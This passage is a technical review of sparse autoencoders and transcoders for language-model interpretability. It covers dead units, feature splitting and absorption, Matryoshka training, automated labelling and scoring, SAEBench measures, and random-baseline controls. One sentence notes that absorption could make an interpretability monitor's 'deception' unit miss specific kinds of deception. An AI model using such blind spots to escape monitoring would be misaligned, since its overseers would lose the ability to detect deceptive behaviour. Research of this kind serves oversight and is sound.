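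$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A transcoder takes an MLP's input $x$ and is trained to predict the MLP's output. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct its own input, approximates a state. The TopK and JumpReLU activation functions also work in transcoders.

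This makes the connections between layers easier to read. If unit $i$ writes the direction $d_i$ and unit $j$ in a later layer has the encoder row $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so an analyst can list every earlier unit that could directly activate $j$, including those that are inactive in the current text. By contrast, the strength of a connection between SAE features on either side of an MLP changes with the input. Before looking at any text, Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the encoder row of a unit in GPT-2's first layer with the model's token vectors. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the unit detects Polish and similar surnames.

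"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were judged interpretable. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also damaged the model's predictions no more than equally sparse SAEs did. However, the learning rate was tuned only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

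A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}x$, which reproduces the linear part of the MLP. McDougall and colleagues found that this term lowers the error, but the extra matrix acts on every token and has no units to label. Transcoders can also have different training targets. Those in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* predict the whole residual stream after the MLP, which includes the MLP's input, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of ordinary transcoders.

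A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all the MLPs together. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

If several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, single-layer transcoders need a unit for each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one unit for all of them. McDougall and colleagues traced which units led to a prediction and found that the resulting graphs were smaller with CLTs than with single-layer transcoders. Neither method replaces attention, so the original model still has to compute it.

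The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers. The 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B form 136 pairs of a layer the CLT reads from and a layer it writes to. With the 65,536 units per layer used in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a training library, a matrix for every pair would add up to 18 billion weights, compared with about one billion in the model itself. The training run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. To reduce the computation required, McDougall and colleagues start from trained single-layer models and, working up from the earliest layer, leave out units that duplicate ones already chosen.

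### Dead units

A dead unit is one that has stopped firing, so it uses memory without representing anything. Analysts find dead units by counting activations over a long sample, usually 10 million tokens. A unit for something extremely rare can also stay silent throughout the sample, so the number of units counted as dead depends on the sample's length.

Dead units are more common in wider SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of units were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. A strict sparsity setting also contributes. In the GPT-2 run in *CLT-Forge*, the number of dead units rose as the sparsity penalty increased, while the explained variance peaked early and then fell.

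Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by resampling. At four points during training, they looked for units that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They reset each one to point toward an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly and gave it a small encoder row so that it would fire only weakly at first. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each unit initially detected the direction it wrote. They also added an auxiliary loss that trained the dead units to predict the error left by the active ones. Up to 90% of units died without such measures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used them. *Qwen-Scope* uses the auxiliary loss at a weight of 1/32 and reports almost no dead units in nearly all of its SAEs.

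Counting dead units can miss another group of units that fire on about one token in ten million. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of these units and think they are a by-product of training. They recommend plotting how often every unit fires, because these units form a separate peak in the plot.

### Splitting

Splitting happens when one unit in a narrow SAE corresponds to several in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues observed this in units for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 units had one base64 unit, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 units had many more base64 units.

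Splitting can therefore reveal real distinctions, but it doesn't always subdivide units neatly, because they can split and merge with others as the width grows.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) detects splitting by training a classifier on the best single unit for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. It counts the concept as split if adding a unit raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had separate units for words starting with "l" and "L". An analyst can combine these units, so Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting harmless.

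### Absorption and Matryoshka training

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma-2-2B SAE, unit 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. Unit 1085, which fires on forms of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether unit 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from the activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". Unit 1085 was only about a fifth as similar to this direction as unit 6510 was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting unit 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Zeroing the unit had almost no effect if they removed the "starts with S" direction from it beforehand.

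The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The word "short" always contains both, so $x = s + t$. Two units with activations of 1 reconstruct it perfectly at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single unit along $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ with an activation of $\sqrt2$ also reconstructs it perfectly, but the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. If the general unit has the encoder row $s - t$, it gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short", so the SAE has a lower loss when its "starts with S" unit doesn't activate on "short". TopK creates a similar incentive, because replacing two active units with one lets another unit activate.

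Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE's unit for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second feature was active. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, across L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

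The passages that activate a unit most strongly can't reveal absorption, because they never include the cases where the unit should activate but doesn't. Chanin and colleagues instead look for words that the probe classifies correctly, but on which all the first-letter units are inactive and one other unit has a dominant effect on the spelling. This method probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several units share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has moved the letter information to another position. The practical risk is greatest in monitoring, where a unit labelled "deception" could miss specific kinds of deception that have their own units.

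Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to reduce absorption. It orders the units and requires several nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}, \qquad m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the estimate from the first $m$ units only. Suppose the smallest group contains the unit for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general unit fires on "short", the small group's estimate lacks only $t$, for a squared error of 1. If the unit does not fire, the estimate lacks both directions and the error is 2, so the loss now penalizes the gap. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the usual result as broad, widely reused features in the small groups and specific ones in the larger groups.

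The protection works only if the general unit belongs to a smaller group than the specific one. Google DeepMind reports that Matryoshka training fixed certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope, but McDougall and colleagues call it an open question whether the training resolves splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy of features into the SAE, still uses the first-letter test to measure both problems.

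### Unexplained error

The usual measure of how much of the activation an SAE captures is the explained variance, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 when it is perfect. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 0.65, and the two cross-layer transcoders in *CLT-Forge* reached about 0.75.

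The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct may be small in squared error but important to the model's predictions, so analysts replace the activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with an SAE of 16 million units in GPT-4. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction also recovered 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero, but zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale.

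McDougall and colleagues reduce this damage in some of their SAEs with a short second stage of training that penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities as well as the squared error. Some of the error may remain however large the SAE is. Gao and colleagues could fit their results better by assuming an error that more units and training would not remove, possibly because part of the activation is unstructured noise.

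Low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE has learned the right units. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything with one active unit per token by having a unit for every possible activation. In tests on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct the data well but recover the known features poorly. The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting weights.

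### Choosing the settings

The hardest trade-offs are in choosing the width and sparsity. Adding units reduces error and captures rarer features, but Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and three times the compute.

Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter units in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer cases but were wrong more often. The best balance was an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied between letters, so they warn against treating these values as optimal in general.

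| Choice | Option | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | MLP neurons | Shows how neurons combine into features |
| | Residual stream | Cheaper; includes what all earlier layers wrote |
| Network | SAE | Works at any site; simplest to train |
| | Transcoder | Connections through MLPs can be read from the weights |
| | Cross-layer transcoder | One unit can cover a feature that several layers write |
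| Width | Narrow | Cheap; broad features; less absorption |
| | Wide | Rare and specific features; lower error |
| L0 | Low | Fewer units to read per token; fewer false detections |
| | High | Lower error; fewer missed cases |
| Sparsity method | ReLU with L1 | Ordinary gradients; number of active units can vary |
| | TopK | Exact L0; no shrinkage; little tuning |
| | BatchTopK | No shrinkage; more units for complicated tokens |
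| | JumpReLU | No shrinkage; a separate threshold for each unit |
| Loss | Plain | One reconstruction to compute |
| | Matryoshka | Keeps broad features; less incentive for absorption |

### From one layer to whole model families

In 2023, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large models, since even Cunningham and colleagues had only tested them on models with up to 410 million parameters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 times as many units as a 10,000-neuron layer would have 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model.

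| Year | Model | Units per SAE | Published scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activation vectors |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | One layer |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | One layer; 40 billion tokens |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | 16,000 and 65,000, among others | About 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes (Gemma Scope 2) | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 1 trillion trained parameters in total |
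| 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (*Qwen-Scope*) | 32,000 to 128,000 | All layers of each model |

The Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with 34 million features is the widest in the table, but it had fewer working units than the GPT-4 SAE: about 12 million compared with about 15 million, after subtracting dead units.

The open releases that followed covered more layers with narrower SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but it offers the width of 1 million only for the residual stream at four depths. It includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. *Qwen-Scope* trains two SAEs for each layer of its seven models, 544 in total, with a $K$ of 50 or 100. For the two mixture-of-experts models, it adds SAEs with 64 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, compared with 16 times for the others.

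A small research group can now train a single SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, in about 12 hours each on one A100 graphics processor. Training on every layer of a larger model still takes far more hardware. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* used 32 H200 processors to train transcoders for the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

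## Labelling features and scoring the labels

A trained SAE can have millions of units, far too many for people to interpret by hand. Analysts therefore have a language model write a label for each unit, then measure how well the label predicts where the unit fires. The same procedure works for neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues started this line of work with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short label for it. Given only that label and a passage, it then estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations. OpenAI released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 but called the labels imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires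 on every text about a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident labels.

### From simulation to detection

Estimating every activation, known as simulation, is expensive. It is also more detailed than necessary, because a learned feature is silent on almost all text and most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a yes-or-no test called detection. Their pipeline has four steps:

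1. Run the model on 10 million tokens and record where each unit fires.
2. For each unit, select 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it, mark the active tokens and list their activations.
3. Ask a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the pattern in a short label.
4. Give a judge model the label and a shuffled set of new, unmarked passages, and ask which ones activate the unit.

Detection is cheaper than simulation because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token. With 100 passages per unit and a Llama 70B judge, Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $588 per 100,000 units, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods.

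In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. The two tests can give different results. One unit in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because", and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It was specific enough for the judge to recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but too vague about the contexts in which the unit fires.

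Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the units' passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

All three tests use only the input. Another Gemma unit makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that the label should describe the unit's effect on the output instead.

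### An AutoInterp score worked by hand

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a small version of the detection test. GPT-4o-mini labels a neuron from its strongest passages. It then classifies 20 new passages using only the label. The neuron fires on ten of them and is silent on the other ten. Suppose the label is "loud sounds" and the judge answers as follows:

| | Judge answers "active" | Judge answers "silent" |
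|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires (10 passages) | 8 | 2 |
| Neuron is silent (10 passages) | 1 | 9 |

The judge is right 8 + 9 = 17 times out of 20, so the AutoInterp score is 0.85. The two misses could mean the label is slightly too narrow, and the false alarm could mean it is slightly too broad.

Chance is 0.5 because the two groups are the same size. A judge that ignores the passages and answers "active" with probability $p$ will, on average, get $10p$ of the ten active passages and $10(1-p)$ of the ten silent ones right. The total is $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ correct answers out of 20, whatever $p$ is.

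A score from 20 passages is imprecise. If the judge is right 85% of the time in the long run, its score will typically vary by about 0.08 from one set of passages to the next. Pure guessing would give about 2% of useless labels a fairly good score of 0.75 or more. Korznikov and colleagues average over 100 neurons, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.05.

The balanced sample also makes the task much easier than finding the unit's passages in ordinary text. Suppose the unit fires on one passage in 1,000. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the judge in the example would select 8 of the 10 passages that activate the unit in a sample of 10,000, along with 999 of the 9,990 that don't. Fewer than 1% of its selections would be correct, even though the label scores 0.85.

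### Human ratings, rubrics and sort evals

People can also rate the units directly. Ye and colleagues took 50 units each from an SAE, a transcoder, a layer's neurons and the same neurons after TopK. Without knowing each unit's source, one author read the ten passages that most strongly activated it and classed the unit as superficial (such as a particular word), conceptual (such as a topic) or uninterpretable.

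Hiding each unit's source from the annotator only partly worked. The annotator correctly guessed the source of 86% of the unfiltered neurons, whose activations tended to be small and variable, but accuracy for the other three sources was 13% to 28%, near the 25% expected from guessing. There was also only one annotator, so the results can't show how often two people would agree. With 50 units, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

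A language model can rate a label's specificity using a rubric. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate activations from 0, when the label is irrelevant to the passage, to 3, when it cleanly identifies the active text. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the unit fires, but not whether the unit fires whenever the concept is present. For example, a unit labelled "starts with S" could get full marks even if it doesn't fire on "short".

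In a sort eval, which Shabalin and Piotrowski ran on neurons, a judge assigns an extra passage to one of two units. The test needs no label, so a badly written label can't lower the score. However, the score depends on which units the analyst pairs. A polysemantic unit for cooking and law is easy to distinguish from a unit for football, while two monosemantic units, one for red wine and one for white, may be hard to tell apart.

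### SAEBench and sparse probing

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures in one suite and reports results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The measures are reconstruction, AutoInterp, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and unlearning. The last tests whether forcing selected units to negative values removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge.

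The measures often rank SAEs differently. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of the eight measures, although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the results into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

Sparse probing starts from a known concept and looks for units that predict it. SAEBench does this with 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a text or a person's profession from a biography. It averages every unit's activation over the tokens in each passage. It then selects the $k$ units whose averages differ most between passages with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them and tests it on new passages.

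With $k = 1$, the test shows whether any single unit predicts the concept. With higher $k$, it can find concepts split across several units, but a good score is then weaker evidence about each unit. For example, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an accuracy of 0.72 at $k = 1$ and 0.85 at $k = 5$ for one Gemma-2-2B SAE.

Even at $k = 1$, a high score does not prove that the unit represents the concept, because the unit only has to separate the two groups of passages in the dataset. Suppose a unit fires on the word "hospital", which appears in 90% of nurses' biographies and 10% of the others. It would identify nurses with 90% accuracy without representing "nurse". Choosing the best of thousands of units makes finding such a substitute more likely. The classifier also learns its own threshold, so the test does not penalise a unit for firing too often,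 as Chanin points out. This is how neurons could do well on the earlier word-pair test without representing the pairs.

### Testing whether units keep concepts apart

RAVEL tests whether an analyst can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, it runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE and trains a mask that selects which unit activations to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still name French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

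Because the mask can select many units, a good result shows that some group of units separates the facts, but not that each unit has a clear meaning. Averaging the isolation and cause scores can also mislead, since an edit that does nothing gets a perfect isolation score. Ye and colleagues measured an isolation score of 0.985 and a cause score of 0.002 for one Gemma-2-2B SAE, which average to 0.49 even though the edits almost never worked.

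Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. If all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier for profession will also learn to rely on gender. The analyst sets the units most associated with gender to zero and measures how much this improves the classifier's accuracy on profession. A high score means that a small group of units carried most of the information about gender and little about profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes. Removing the units for one class should lower the accuracy of that class's classifier and leave the others intact.

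The absorption score in SAEBench is based on the first-letter test described earlier, but it omits the ablation step so that it also works in late layers. Let $p$ be the direction that a linear probe has found for a word's first letter. An active unit with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$. The score is the share that comes from absorbing units instead of the main first-letter units:

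$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the main units contribute 1 and the absorbing units contribute 4, the score is 0.8. The score is zero when the main units account for all of the first-letter information in the model's activation. SAEBench averages the score over many words, but it tests only spelling, so a low average does not rule out absorption of other concepts.

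### Coherence without labels

Some measures need neither a label nor a list of concepts, because they only check whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. One method converts each input to a vector with a separate encoder model and averages the similarity between the vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on the encoder. Pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, and CLIP consistently gave the highest coherence scores.

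The Tversky Monosemanticity Score instead compares inputs by the SAE's own units. For two inputs that activate a unit, it divides the number of units active on both by the number active on at least one. If one picture activates units for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates units for wings, beaks and sky, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. The unit's score is the average of this ratio over many pairs.

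This measures shared context as well as shared meaning, so a unit that responded only to red could score poorly because red things have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński tested the measure only on image models and image-text models, so its usefulness for language models is still unclear.

### How the choice of passages and judge moves the score

The passages that the labelling model reads affect both the label and its score. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the strongest passages for one unit led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. Passages from the full range of activations led to a broader label that included "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a unit connected with food, the full range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the label from the strongest passages.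 On average, labels from the full range did better, but a test that used only the strongest passages would not show this advantage.

The choice of passages where the unit is silent matters as much as the choice of passages where it fires. Suppose a unit fires on "bank" only in texts about money, but its label is "the word bank". Random silent passages rarely contain the word, so a judge using the label to predict where the unit fires would make almost no mistakes, even though the label is wrong. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar units, which makes the test much harder.

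The proportion of silent passages also changes the chance level. SAEBench uses ten random passages, two of the strongest and two sampled by activation strength. If the unit is silent on all ten random passages, a judge that always answers "silent" scores 10/14, or 0.71. The judge from the worked example, with the same error rates, would score 0.87, which is only 0.16 above this chance level. On the balanced test it scored 0.85, which is 0.35 above the chance level of 0.5. An AutoInterp score of 0.78 is therefore weak in SAEBench but much better on the balanced test.

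Scores also depend on the judge model. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges gave lower scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B, but the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar.

Dead units can change an SAE's average score even more. SAEBench leaves them out and samples 1,000 units that fire. If the live units average 0.80 and 65% of all units are dead, as in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, counting each dead unit as 0.5 lowers the average to 0.61. The number of dead units also depends on the text. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of units never fired on a 10-million-token sample of web text, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

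### How repeatable the scores are

Chanin ran the SAEBench measures five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread in the scores to calculate how much two SAEs' scores must differ, if each is scored once, for the difference to be reliable with 95% confidence.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
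| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| AutoInterp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 units removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds do not include differences between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's final score and sparse probing on the larger set of datasets at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. With 500 units removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse, and Chanin recommends using neither measure.

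In the table, AutoInterp looks fairly stable when averaged over many units. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) instead examined the scores of individual units in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the text source, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels or the wording of the labels, and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between units. A share of 1 means the scores repeat perfectly, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

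For detection, the value was 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models when only the wording of the label changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the passages changed. The ten best units in one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best in another only slightly more than expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, with values of 0.24 and 0.27, although it had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' work.

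The choice of passages can also affect scores more than the SAE design does. In Pythia-160M, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. This noise could hide a real difference in quality between the designs. The experiment used only one judge model and one layer of each language model.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking a set of scores by repeating the measurement with several random draws. The repeatability value should be at least 0.5, and the best units in different draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text source, how they selected the passages, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels and at least one measure of stability.

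## Checking the scores against random and known cases

The tests described so far measure whether units look meaningful, and an SAE can score consistently well on them without having found the features the model learned. Researchers therefore use three kinds of control. They run the same tests on SAEs or models with random parts, train SAEs on data whose features they already know, and retrain the same SAE from different random weights.

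### SAEs with random parts

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines in which training cannot freely change one of the SAE's two matrices:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions that the units write stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
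- With a frozen encoder, random directions determine when each unit fires, and only the decoder learns.

They trained the baselines with the same data, width and L0 as ordinary SAEs and then ran the same tests on all of them. For the frozen decoder, they drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, which made the baseline stronger. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

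| Measure | Trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. These baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The frozen decoder did well on probing but poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite.

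The trained SAEs usually beat the baselines, though often only slightly. Across three layers in two models, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and baselines were equally good. The editing scores at the other two layers are even weaker evidence, because trained and frozen SAEs both scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5.

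The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that any unit can turn far enough to match an arbitrary feature, but this rules out only exact alignment. They also tried a stricter limit, which kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.95 or above. This lowers the highest possible similarity with a feature at right angles to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These two scores therefore depend little on whether the decoder directions are right.

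AutoInterp scores did drop when the encoder was random. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. This makes sense because a label describes when a unit fires, which the encoder determines. A high AutoInterp score is some evidence that the encoder has learned something, but little evidence that the decoder directions match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. They did not run the baselines on transcoders.

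### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another way to run a random control is to train an ordinary SAE on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their original, untrained weights. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping or replacing the token vectors. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 units from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing.

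The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

This is probably because a random network still gives a repeated word a recognisable vector. An SAE can assign a unit to that word, and a label such as "the word *nature*" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring the entropy of each unit's activation across tokens, which is zero if the unit fires on a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way, a difference that the fuzzing scores had not shown.

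Text may also have a sparse structure of its own that random layers preserve. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active properties of the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are active, so an SAE could still find them. In small experiments, random MLPs also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle how much each effect contributes.

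Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not show that a feature comes from learned computation, and they recommend random models as a routine baseline. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Critics in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the results but blamed the scoring. One pointed out that all three example features from a random model in the paper's appendix were single-token features, which are the easiest to label. The same critic recalled that Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in their one-layer model in 2023 and found only single-token units and units they could not interpret sensibly. Both sides therefore largely agree that the average score hides a real difference between trained and random models.

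Sparse probing has the same weakness. Ye and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.798 from a randomly initialised Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.846 from an SAE on the trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.837 and 0.879. In both cases, the random model achieved more than 85% of the SAE's advantage over guessing.

### Measuring recovery when the features are known

Random baselines show whether a score is too easy to achieve, but not whether the units are correct. To find that out, researchers need a case where they know the true features. They then usually measure the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

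$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over all true directions $u_i$, of the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and the learned direction $r_j$ most similar to it. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the highest similarities are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9.

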